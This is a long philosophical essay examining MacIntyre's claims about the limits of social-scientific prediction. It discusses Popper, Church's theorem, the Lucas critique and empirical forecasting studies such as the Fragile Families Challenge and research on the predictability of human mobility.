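MacIntyre borrowed one argument from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that a science of behaviour with genuine laws would have to avoid words such as "believes", "intends" and "fears". One reason is that we often can't agree on whether someone believes something, so we can't properly test a law about beliefs. Quine concluded that science should do without these words. MacIntyre concluded instead that if we can't understand people without mentioning their beliefs, our understanding of them can't take the form of laws.

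Donald Davidson developed a related argument in *Mental Events* (1970). Suppose someone proposes as a law that people order the dish they most want, provided they believe it is available. As far as anyone knows, Dana most wants soup, but she orders a salad. Before giving up the law, we would suspect that she wanted the salad more, or thought the soup had run out. We decide what people want and believe partly by looking for an interpretation that makes their behaviour as a whole reasonable, which is not how we determine a physical property such as a stone's weight. Davidson concluded that there can be no strict laws for predicting and explaining mental events.

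He still thought that every mental event is also a physical event, and that strict physical laws cover it when it is described in physical terms. Rough generalisations about what people want and do can be useful, but making them exact would require a different vocabulary. His argument therefore doesn't rule out predicting Dana's lunch from her habits.

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1971) gave three reasons why exact prediction is impossible in the human sciences. First, nobody can shield a society from outside influences, just as nobody can shield the weather. Second, we can't measure the meaning of people's actions as finely as physicists measure length, and slightly different interpretations may lead to very different forecasts. Third, and most fundamentally in his view, people partly define themselves, so as their ideas about themselves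 change, we may need concepts that don't yet exist to describe them. Nobody in 1500 had the concepts to describe the Puritan rebellion or Soviet society, whereas Newton's concepts describe the solar system's future as well as its past.

Taylor was arguing against *exact* prediction, and his comparison with the weather leaves room for approximate prediction. Meteorologists can't isolate the atmosphere, but they forecast tomorrow's temperature well. His point about concepts also matters less when a prediction is less detailed. Someone who could not have understood the youth culture of the 1970s might still have predicted how many teenagers there would be.

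The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek thought the main obstacle was missing information. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) he distinguished predicting a particular event from predicting a pattern. An economist who knows the general principles by which prices respond to one another can predict that a price ceiling below the market price will cause a shortage. But the economist would also need countless facts about individual buyers and sellers, which nobody could collect, to calculate every price next year. Hayek, unlike MacIntyre, thought theories about society could be genuine and testable, because a predicted pattern rules out some outcomes. But he too concluded that officials don't know enough to direct a society in detail.

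### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

MacIntyre gave the Phillips curve as one example of a failed law. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found, in almost a century of British data, that wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment. Economists soon applied the idea to prices, and some thought a government could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation.

In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that this choice would not last, because people would come to expect the inflation. A simplified equation illustrates their reasoning:

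inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (6 − unemployment),

with every quantity in per cent. As long as people expect inflation of 2 per cent, unemployment of 8 per cent goes with inflation of 1 per cent, and unemployment of 4 per cent goes with inflation of 3 per cent. An economist who plotted these years would see a stable curve. Now suppose the government keeps unemployment at 4 per cent for four years, and people expect each year's inflation to match the last.

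| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Inflation according to the old curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 1% |

In the fifth year the government gives up and lets unemployment rise to 8 per cent. Inflation falls only to 5 per cent, so the country has stagflation, which is high unemployment and high inflation at once. Several countries had stagflation in the 1970s, when rising oil prices made it worse.

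MacIntyre wrote that no economist predicted stagflation, which is too harsh. Friedman and Phelps predicted that the old relationship between inflation and unemployment would break down if governments tried to exploit it, though they didn't say when this would happen or how bad it would be. This was a successful prediction of a pattern, in Hayek's sense.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned the lesson into a general criticism of economic models, now called the Lucas critique. A model's equations describe how people behaved under past policies. Since people's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect, a new policy may change the equations. Lucas accepted that the large models of his day might make good short-term forecasts, but denied that economists could use them to predict the effects of alternative policies, which MacIntyre's manager claims to know.

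Lucas proposed building models on things that policy changes don't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. In the example, the equation that includes expectations remains true throughout, and an official who knew it could have predicted all five years. The Phillips curve failed because it held only while expectations stayed the same. The Lucas critique is therefore a reason to distrust relationships that depend on current policy, but it doesn't rule out stable relationships underlying them. Economists still disagree about how stable preferences are.

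### Are there social laws after all?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether any social generalisation deserves to be called a law, partly because a law has to be more than a true generalisation. Roberts gives the example that every sphere of solid gold is less than a kilometre across. This is probably true throughout the universe, but only because no larger sphere happens to exist. "All seawater is salty" comes closer to being a law, since we can infer from it how a glass of Atlantic water would taste if someone filled one. But the Earth could have had different oceans without violating the laws of nature, so Roberts calls the generalisation too fragile to be a law.

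The usual candidate for a social law is the law of demand. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, an increase in demand for a commodity under perfect competition raises its price if the supply stays constant. The price may still fail to rise for many other reasons, such as a government freeze, so economists add "other things being equal". Roberts calls such generalisations hedged because they allow for exceptions without listing them.

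He argues that any social law would have to be hedged, and that there are no hedged laws. In a joint paper, Earman and Roberts support the second claim by arguing that nobody has satisfactorily explained what would make a hedged law true without making it trivial. If anything that stops the price from rising counts as interference, then "the price will rise unless something interferes" can never be wrong, so it predicts nothing.

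Harold Kincaid, another philosopher of science, replies that a law only has to identify a causal factor. The law of gravitation describes the Earth's pull on a falling leaf, but not the leaf's path, which also depends on the wind. Big Think's *Are There ‘Laws’ in Social Science?* reports that Kincaid likewise regards supply and demand as real causes of prices. Economists can sometimes check that other causes are absent, or measure them and allow for them.

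The comparison with gravity only partly works. Physicists can calculate the exact strength of the pull, and they have a general rule for combining it with other forces. The law of demand gives only the direction of the effect, and economists have no general rule for combining it with fashion, rationing and rumours of a shortage. Kincaid has a good case that economists know something about causes, but MacIntyre never denied this. He called the link between class and education "genuine causal knowledge". They disagree partly about how exact a statement must be to count as a law.

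Others expect social scientists to find better laws in future. *Complexity and social scientific laws*, by Lee McIntyre (not Alasdair MacIntyre), argues that the complexity of society is no reason to stop looking for social laws, because natural scientists have often overcome complexity by describing their subject in new terms. This argument supports continuing the search, but it doesn't give an example of such a law.

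The dispute matters less for prediction than it seems. As Roberts points out, predictors need reliable information about regularities, causes or statistical distributions, which don't have to be laws. Dana's canteen, for example, can forecast its soup sales because its customers' habits are fairly stable. No law of nature guarantees that stability, and the forecast would fail if the office moved.

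MacIntyre's argument about managers therefore needs a weaker premise. He wrote that only law-like generalisations could give managers the predictions they need, but he also admitted that ordinary social generalisations have some predictive power. A hospital manager who knows that admissions rise in January can hire extra nurses in time. The manager can't use this regularity to predict what a completely new policy would do, but can sometimes find out by trying the policy on a few randomly chosen wards. The result may be a good guide to similar wards even if nobody can say exactly how similar they have to be.

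The authority that such knowledge justifies depends partly on how often the predictions are right. MacIntyre suggested that social scientists keep careful records of their errors and study them. He guessed that the errors would be more common in some areas of life than in others.

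## Do MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability hold up?

MacIntyre thought social generalisations would always have exceptions, because research can never remove four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. People have new ideas, they have yet to make many of the decisions that will shape their future, they try to outwit each other, and accidents happen.

Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, had already rejected an early version of MacIntyre's case, which he took to imply that nobody could scientifically explain or predict anything social, and so that social science was impossible. *After Virtue* doesn't imply this. MacIntyre lists many things that people can predict, and he allows that a discovery nobody could have predicted may still be explained afterwards.

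### The invention of the wheel

MacIntyre takes his first example from Karl Popper, whose lectures he attended as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, since predicting it would require already having the concept. He applies this to special relativity, quantum mechanics, Greek tragedy and Martin Luther's doctrine of salvation by faith alone.

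Popper had used the same idea against Marxism and other theories that claim to know the laws of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. The argument's main steps are as follows.

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
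3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.

Popper supported the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only because Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. A teacher could likewise say that students can't know the answers they don't know, but this wouldn't prove that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. The objection is correct but barely weakens Popper's argument. He only has to add that people will keep making discoveries nobody anticipated, and the article agrees that they probably will.

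The third step is weaker. As Mises Wire also points out, we may be unable to predict every important development and still be able to predict some. A follower of Popper could reply that a new discovery might upset any forecast, even one unrelated to science, but the risk varies a great deal. A new source of energy could easily upset a forecast of the oil price forty years from now. A new drug could change how many people will be over eighty in twenty years, but no discovery can raise that number above the number of people over sixty today.

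Popper drew a narrower conclusion than his third step suggests. He wrote that he had refuted historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events, and that economists, for example, could still predict what will happen under given conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had shown neither that laws of social development are impossible nor that we could never know them.

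MacIntyre limits his claim to *radically* new concepts because writers such as Jules Verne described flying machines before anyone had built one. He says that anyone who knew what birds and machines were could combine the two ideas, so the flying machine was new but not radically new. This distinction is hard to apply, because a wheel could equally well be a combination of a sledge and a rolling log. If combinations of familiar ideas don't count as radically new, the argument may not cover the wheel, which is its own example.

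### Predicting a solution without finding it

The Stone Age prophet ran into a problem because he named the invention. He could instead have predicted that within ten years, ten people would be able to move a stone that then took forty. He would not have needed the concept of a wheel to make this prediction, and the invention of the wheel could still have made it come true.

MacIntyre considers only predictions with a rational basis, not lucky guesses. But there can be good evidence that people will solve a problem even if nobody yet knows how. Mises Wire mentions that some people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set. MacIntyre himself makes a prediction about the growth of knowledge when he says that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely.

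Forecasters sometimes get the date roughly right too. The scientists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 planned to finish in fifteen years. In 2003 they announced that they had finished, using faster machines than any that existed when they started, although some stretches of the genome took almost two more decades. By contrast, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that researchers would learn to control fusion energy within twenty years, and seventy years later no power station used it. The genome researchers already had a working method and needed to make it faster and cheaper, whereas nobody in 1955 knew how to control fusion. The wheel argument can't explain why one forecast was more accurate, because it applies equally to both projects.

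The argument also stops applying once somebody has the new idea. The prophet can't predict the invention of the wheel, but once it has been invented, he can predict that his neighbours will soon be using it. Inventions often take decades to change a society, so much of what will happen in the next ten years depends on ideas that people already have.

### Church's theorem and the future of mathematics

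MacIntyre's second argument about new knowledge doesn't depend on Popper's. It starts from Church's theorem that no mechanical procedure can decide for every formula whether it is provable.

1. Suppose that a program had information about the present state and past history of mathematics, and about the talents and energies of living mathematicians. It uses this to pick out formulas in, say, number theory that nobody has yet proved or disproved but that somebody will prove within ten years.
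2. The program doesn't have to find all such formulas, "but only some of them".
3. It would have to contain a procedure for separating formulas that are provable but not yet proved from all the others.
4. Church's theorem gives us the strongest reasons to believe that there is no such procedure for any system rich enough to express arithmetic.
5. So it is "a truth of logic" that nobody will ever write the program, and the future of mathematics is unpredictable.

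The mistake is in the third step. Church's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for *every* formula, but a program that only needs to find some provable formulas can ignore the rest.

Such a program can go through all possible texts in order of length, check whether each is a correct proof, and print the formula at the end of each one that is. If it runs forever, it will eventually print every provable formula and never print an unprovable one. This is consistent with Church's theorem because if a formula hasn't appeared yet, we can't tell from the output whether it ever will. Similarly, an observer waiting for a program to stop can't tell whether it ever will just from the fact that it is still running.

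The objection that this program predicts nothing, because a formula already has a proof by the time the program prints it, repeats the wheel argument and has nothing to do with Church's theorem. A forecaster can also predict that somebody will prove a statement without having a proof of it herself. Suppose she picks a fifty-digit odd number at random. Only about one in 57 such numbers is prime, and a computer can test hers in a fraction of a second. Before anyone runs the test, she can predict that somebody will soon prove her number is not prime, with a 98 per cent chance of being right.

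Computers have proved some interesting theorems, which are presumably the kind MacIntyre was thinking of, though Church's theorem doesn't distinguish between interesting formulas and dull ones. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians failed to answer this for about sixty years. In 1996 EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after searching for about eight days. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used two AI systems, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, to settle a question about factorials from Paul Erdős's list of unsolved problems, with a proof that a computer could check line by line. These programs did not forecast what human mathematicians would do, but each identified a formula that was provable and not yet proved. According to the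 third step, doing that requires an impossible procedure.

The ten-year deadline further weakens the argument. Any proof found in the next ten years must be short enough to write down or store in a computer. We can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most a million symbols by checking every text up to that length. With an alphabet of a hundred symbols, there are about 10<sup>2,000,000</sup> such texts, so nobody could finish the search, but the obstacle is computing time rather than undecidability.

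Logic doesn't even rule out somebody writing a program that finds *all* the formulas. Mathematicians will prove only finitely many in ten years, so there is a program that simply prints the right list, and somebody might write it by luck. The difficulty is knowing which answer to trust, as it is when predicting whether one particular program will stop.

Later in the chapter, MacIntyre denies that he has proved prediction impossible, and says that even introducing "Church's thesis" doesn't contribute to such a proof. (He means Church's theorem, which is a different claim from the Church-Turing thesis.) His denial is hard to reconcile with calling his conclusion a truth of logic. His premise about decision procedures, which he suspects critics will question, is correct, and the problem is what he infers from it.

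### What Church's theorem does imply

Church's theorem does imply a weaker limit on predicting mathematics. No computable function of a formula's length puts an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof.

To see why, suppose there were such a function, B. Every provable formula of *n* symbols would then have a proof of at most B(*n*) symbols. To decide whether a formula was provable, we could calculate B(*n*) and check every text up to that length. If none of them proved the formula, the formula would have no proof. This procedure would decide provability for every formula, which Church's theorem rules out. So for any limit that a program can calculate from a formula's length, some provable formula has no proof within that limit.

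Mathematicians who have searched for a proof of a short conjecture without finding one therefore have no general way to work out how much further to look before giving up. They may be able to work this out for a particular conjecture, or find a disproof. This limit matters much less for predicting whether anyone will prove a conjecture in the next ten years than for predicting whether anyone *ever* will.

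MacIntyre also infers from his argument that nobody could have rationally predicted Turing's 1936 proof, or the work on computers that depended on it. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy did predict the result, though not the proof. In a 1928 lecture, he said that there was "of course" no set of rules for telling whether any given formula was provable, since such rules would put mathematicians out of work. But he gave no hint of the concept Turing would need for the proof, the Turing machine, or of how engineers' use of it would change people's lives.

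### Decisions not yet made

MacIntyre's argument about decisions starts from the seemingly trivial point that I can't predict which of two actions I will choose while I am still deciding between them. Other people may be able to, if they know enough about me. But MacIntyre points out that these observers can't predict the decisions they have yet to make themselves, some of which will affect what I do. So no observer can fully predict my actions, or those of any other agent.

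MacIntyre considers a possible counterexample. A chess player knows from experience that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. He is hesitating between his knight and his bishop when he learns that his twin faced the same position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the move his twin made. MacIntyre replies that the player still can't predict whether he will move the knight or the bishop. MacIntyre therefore restricts his premise to predictions that describe the action in the terms in which the person is choosing.

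Suppose the player also learns that his twin moved the knight. He can then predict that he will move the knight, which is exactly how he would describe his choice. MacIntyre doesn't discuss this version, but he could say that the player has in effect decided once he knows what he will do. That would make the premise true by definition, because a decision would count as unmade only while the person can't predict it. Yet Dana may know that she will probably have soup even if she hasn't thought about lunch.

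Even if we accept the premise, an observer's ignorance of his own choices doesn't affect every forecast. Suppose the canteen's manager hasn't decided whether to serve cake or fruit for pudding tomorrow, and his choice will affect whether ten of his two hundred customers order soup. He can still predict the number of portions of soup to within ten. If the choice of pudding makes no difference to Dana, he can predict her order as well as before. MacIntyre allows for this by saying that the observer fails only *insofar as* he can't predict his own effect on other people. How much this limits him depends on the case, and it may not limit an observer who merely watches at all.

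The argument also doesn't affect the kind of prediction MacIntyre's managers claim to make. A manager choosing between two policies needs to know what would happen under each, not which one he will choose. Before he decides between cake and fruit, the canteen manager may be able to say that cake would reduce soup sales by ten portions and that fruit wouldn't.

Finally, MacIntyre concludes that the future is to an important degree unpredictable "as such", and not only for particular people, but this doesn't follow, because each observer may fail to predict something that another observer can predict. Two colleagues, for example, may each be unable to foresee their own decision while easily foreseeing the other's. Similarly, the theorems about programs that defeat their predictors don't show that any one program defeats every predictor, because each predictor may fail on a different program.

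### Several games at once

MacIntyre next considers political scientists who hoped to predict behaviour with game theory. He mentions the regress in which each player tries to guess what the other has guessed. Game theorists have since analysed this regress much more exactly. His other objections are about how textbook games differ from real situations.

In real conflicts, people hide information and spread false information, which may mislead observers as well as opponents. MacIntyre concludes that losers are easier to predict than winners, because winning requires successful deception. This is plausible for a surprise attack but not in general. A supermarket can take customers from its rivals by openly advertising low prices. In chess, neither player can hide a piece, and even someone who couldn't predict a single move can easily predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner.

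People also play several games at once. In MacIntyre's example, employers, union leaders and government officials are negotiating a long-term contract for a major industry, and they have interests beyond the obvious ones. Some of the union leaders are about to retire and will have to go back to the shop floor unless the employers or the government offer them good jobs. The employers hope to get a different government contract later. One of the officials may run for election in a district where he will need union members' votes. A move that makes no sense in the wage negotiation may make sense in one of these other games.

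Nothing in this example is unpredictable in principle. A journalist who finds out about the retirements and the election can take them into account, and a game theorist can include them in the players' payoffs. The example shows that outsiders usually don't know enough to do this.

MacIntyre's deepest objection is that real situations have no fixed list of players, pieces and places. He describes a board game about the Battle of Gettysburg that accurately reproduces the terrain, the units and the timing. A moderately good player can win it for the Confederates, although their general, Robert E. Lee, was a better commander and lost the real battle. MacIntyre attributes this to the player knowing from the start which units will take part, how long the preliminaries will last and where the fighting will stop. Lee knew none of this, nor that he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg.

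The war-game example illustrates the point well but is weak evidence for it. The player's opponent is also an amateur, whereas Lee faced a professional army. Designers also usually give both sides a reasonable chance so that the game will sell. And Lee might have won the real battle if he could have fought it ten times.

MacIntyre also gives an example of a real forecast that failed. In 1968 Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell published a computer simulation of the Vietnam War. They used some generalisations that the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had drawn from the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. In Richardson's basic model of an arms race, the rate at which a country's arms spending *x* changes is

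*ky* − *ax* + *g*,

where *y* is the rival's spending, and *k*, *a* and *g* are constants that represent fear of the rival, the burden of the cost and long-standing grievances. A second equation of the same form describes the rival. If both countries have the same constants and *k* is greater than *a*, fear outweighs cost and any gap between spending and its balance point grows. A model of this kind can follow only the quantities that its builders put into it.

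According to MacIntyre, Milstein and Mitchell's simulation of the Vietnam War failed for two reasons. They relied on official American figures, such as the number of Vietcong defectors, which the American military had been systematically falsifying. The Tet offensive of early 1968, in which Vietcong and North Vietnamese forces attacked towns and cities all over South Vietnam, also badly upset their predictions. Milstein and Mitchell suggested that future studies could include the factors that had led to the offensive. MacIntyre replied that there is no complete list of factors to include at the start of such a war, and that we can draw one up only in retrospect.

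The Tet offensive doesn't quite support this reply. Its planners knew it was coming and kept it secret, so it is a better example of hidden information than of a situation with no definite list of factors. MacIntyre is still right that a modeller can't include a factor nobody has thought of. But the modeller can allow for such factors by making the forecast less precise, and can estimate how much less precise to make it from how often similar forecasts have missed. This makes a forecaster less likely to be confidently wrong, though it doesn't help anyone predict the next offensive.

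### Molehills and colds

MacIntyre's last source of unpredictability is pure contingency, meaning trivial accidents with large effects. William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill. At Waterloo, Napoleon had a cold and left much of the command to Marshal Ney. Ney had four horses shot from under him that day, which MacIntyre says affected his judgement and led him to send in the Imperial Guard two hours too late. The historian J. B. Bury traced the foundation of the Roman Empire to the shape of Cleopatra's nose, without which Mark Antony might not have allied himself with Egypt and fought the Battle of Actium. MacIntyre doesn't rely on Bury's claim, but he says that no battle plan can allow for every accident that moles and bacteria might cause.

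It is hard to deny that accidents like these happen and that nobody can foresee them all. How much they limit prediction depends on the question. Nobody could have predicted the molehill, but English law had already settled that William's sister-in-law Anne would succeed him, so anyone could have named the next monarch. If Napoleon had won at Waterloo, he would still have had to face the Austrian and Russian armies on their way to France, so an observer in 1815 could have thought him likely to lose the war without knowing who would win the battle.

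People can also allow for accidents without knowing which will happen. A general keeps troops in reserve, and an insurer knows roughly how many riders will fall from their horses in a year. Accidents do the most damage to forecasts of single events that depend on a few people, such as a battle or a close cabinet vote. When many small accidents happen independently, their effects largely cancel out.

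### A society of computers

To show that his argument doesn't depend on any mysterious freedom of the will, MacIntyre imagines computers that simulate a wide range of human behaviour. They move about, exchange information and reflect on it, compete and cooperate, and choose between courses of action. Each is a fully specified machine whose every movement has a complete mechanical or electronic explanation. MacIntyre argues that they would still face all four kinds of unpredictability. They couldn't predict their own radically new concepts or future proofs, or the outcomes of decisions they had not yet made. They would face the same strategic problems as people, and a power failure could disrupt their plans at any time. He adds that we are probably such computers.

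Horgan reports in *The Popper Paradox* that Popper rejected determinism because it would mean that someone who knew enough physics and chemistry could predict what Mozart would write tomorrow. MacIntyre accepts that determinism may be true but denies that it would make us predictable. *Comments on MacIntyre* (2013) notes that in a later account of why social science is so messy, MacIntyre again avoided Popper's suggestion that human systems are "open".

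MacIntyre made a stronger claim in a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, which The Josias' *God's Knowledge of Future Contingents* quotes and criticises. He said that until a free agent decides, there is no fact about what she will do, so not even God can know it. His examples of unforeseeable acts included a Shakespeare sonnet and an equation of Einstein's. The four sources don't support this claim, because the imagined computers are subject to all four, yet their state and that of their surroundings could still determine everything they will do.

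MacIntyre's computers are unpredictable *to one another*, but he doesn't ask what an outsider could predict. Suppose that the computers are in a sealed building with its own power supply, and that an engineer outside has an exact copy of the whole building running on faster hardware. When the computers are about to have a radically new idea, the engineer will see it first in the copy. Popper's argument still applies to her own knowledge, because she couldn't have predicted that she would learn the idea. But she can predict what ideas the computers will have tomorrow. Her own undecided choices don't affect her predictions as long as she leaves the building alone. The computers can't keep secrets from her, because she can read their memories. She can even predict power failures that start inside the building, though not a lightning strike from outside.

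The engineer can do this only because she has a complete description of the computers, works faster than they do and never interferes. A government that wants to predict its citizens' behaviour has incomplete records, can't run a copy of the country, and has to announce many of its plans to those citizens.

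## How well have lives and societies been predicted when someone kept score?

MacIntyre guessed that if social scientists recorded their failed predictions, the errors would not be randomly distributed. Researchers have kept many such records since he wrote *After Virtue*, and the errors do cluster. Forecasters can usually predict where a person will be at three o'clock tomorrow morning, but they predict a child's school grades six years ahead poorly.

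A poor score doesn't show why the forecasts failed. The forecasters may have lacked information that somebody could have collected, which is a limit of the data. They may have had the information and used it badly, which is a limit of the method. Or the outcome may have depended on chance events that nobody could have foreseen, which is a limit of the process. Researchers can test the method by giving the same data to many forecasters, and test the data by adding more. To measure a limit of the process directly, they have to run the same process several times from the same starting conditions and see how much the results differ, which is seldom possible with a society.

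### R-squared

Many of these records use a score called R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in outcomes that a set of predictions accounts for. It compares the forecaster's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecasts) / (sum of squared errors of the average).

Suppose Dana's canteen sells 80, 90, 110 and 120 portions of soup on four days. Someone who forecasts the average, 100, every day has squared errors of 400, 100, 100 and 400, totalling 1,000. A manager who forecasts 90, 90, 110 and 110 has squared errors totalling 200, so the manager's R² is 1 − 200/1,000 = 0.8. Perfect forecasts have an R² of 1, and forecasts less accurate than using the average every day have an R² below zero.

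Predictions with a low R² are even less accurate than they look. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 11 per cent smaller than always guessing the average would give.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict life outcomes in American families. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large cities around 2000. They covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables about each, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Entrants had to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered eviction or material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

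The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for scoring. This made the task easier than real forecasting, because the teams could learn from other families' outcomes when the children were fifteen.

The best of the 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other outcomes. Salganik and colleagues compared these results with a simple statistical model that used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best teams did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

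Every team predicted most families fairly well and the same few families badly, especially those where the child had an unusual outcome, such as very high or very low grades. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, although their methods varied widely, and combining the predictions hardly helped. This is good evidence that a cleverer analysis of the same data would not have improved the scores much. It leaves open whether someone with other data could have predicted the children's lives.

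R² needs careful interpretation when the outcome is a yes or a no. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted, while 21 per cent had experienced a job loss, which makes the R² scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. A prediction that no family would be evicted would be correct for 94 per cent of the families, but its R² would be about −0.06, and it would be useless to a social worker trying to find those who needed help.

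### Why the predictions of grades failed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the best model had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than predicted. The main interviewer didn't know the children's actual or predicted grades. The table shows three of the children, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4.

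| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the interviews suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and relatives gave her help that the survey had not asked about |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her conflict with her mother was far worse than the survey's lowest answer, "not very close" |

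Another child, Bella, had a happy and stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly, after the researchers had collected the last of the data for the predictions. Her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school.

These explanations are plausible, but explaining a child's grades afterwards is easier than predicting them. Some children who lose a parent still get good grades, so even a forecaster who knew about the death might have predicted Bella's grades wrongly.

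Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into learning error and what they call irreducible error. Learning error, the only part that better methods can reduce, measures how far the prediction is from the true average outcome for all children with exactly the same answers to every question in the data. Irreducible error measures how much those children's outcomes differ from one another.

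Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of questions. A question about helpful neighbours might have reduced the error for Lola. Bella's father died after she was nine, so only a later survey, such as one at fourteen, could have recorded his death. Irreducible error therefore combines limits of the data with limits of the process, and we can't tell from the interviews how large each is.

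Collecting more data doesn't always help. Surveying more families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Asking each family more questions reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because the number of possible combinations of answers grows exponentially. If all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no questions, there would have been 2<sup>12,942</sup> combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a model that considered 1,000 variables only singly and in pairs would require estimating 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children.

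Other kinds of data may be more informative than surveys. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. These results may not apply to children today.

The same outcome can be predictable for a group but not for an individual. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tried to predict how long individual people had lived from basic social and demographic facts. The best method had an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. But an insurer with a hundred thousand customers can forecast next year's deaths quite well.

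### What does "93 per cent predictable" mean?

Daily movement is much easier to predict than school grades. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. The records showed the phone mast nearest each person, locating them to within about three square kilometres. The researchers asked how often the best possible method could predict a person's location in the next hour from their past locations.

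They first estimated the entropy of each person's movements, which here means the average amount of new information, in bits, in each hourly location. Someone who moved at random among 64 places would have an entropy of 6 bits, since 2<sup>6</sup> = 64. The typical entropy was only 0.8 bits, the same uncertainty as a random choice among 1.74 places.

A theorem called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. If a person has entropy S and visits N places, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies

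S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log<sub>2</sub>(N − 1),

where H(Π) is the entropy of an event with probability Π. For S = 0.8 and N = 64, this gives a ceiling of about 93 per cent. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres had almost the same ceiling as people who stayed within about ten.

The headline of Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) is wrong because the study it reports, by Song and colleagues, measured only where people were, and because 93 per cent was an upper limit on accuracy, not the accuracy of actual forecasts. The study also tested a simple rule of guessing the place where the person was most often found at that hour of that day of the week. The rule was right about 70 per cent of the time overall and about 90 per cent at night, but did noticeably worse around lunchtime and early evening.

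The ceiling applies to predictors who know only the person's past locations. A colleague with access to the person's diary might do better.

Much of the high figure comes from people staying where they are. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) used satellite positioning data from 604 people in Copenhagen and found that predictability fell to about 71 per cent when the task was to predict each person's next place, ignoring the time spent in one place. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) found that 20 to 25 per cent of moves were to places the person had not visited before. A method that predicts only places already in the record must get all of those moves wrong.

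According to *Predictability of Complex Systems (2025)*, dividing a map more finely lowers the ceiling on how accurately a person's location can be predicted, though it remains around 90 per cent even for predicting which building they are in. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 88 per cent from the phone records of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. Simple models that used each person's past locations reached 87 per cent for the trajectories the researchers classed as stationary. For these trajectories, a better method could add little without other data.

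### Running history eight times

Record companies spend heavily on market research and still can't reliably pick hits. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested one possible reason by letting the same market develop several times. Their website let 14,341 participants, most recruited from a site for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

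Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each of which showed only its own download counts, starting at zero. They ran the experiment twice, and the second time they listed the songs in order of popularity to make the counts more influential.

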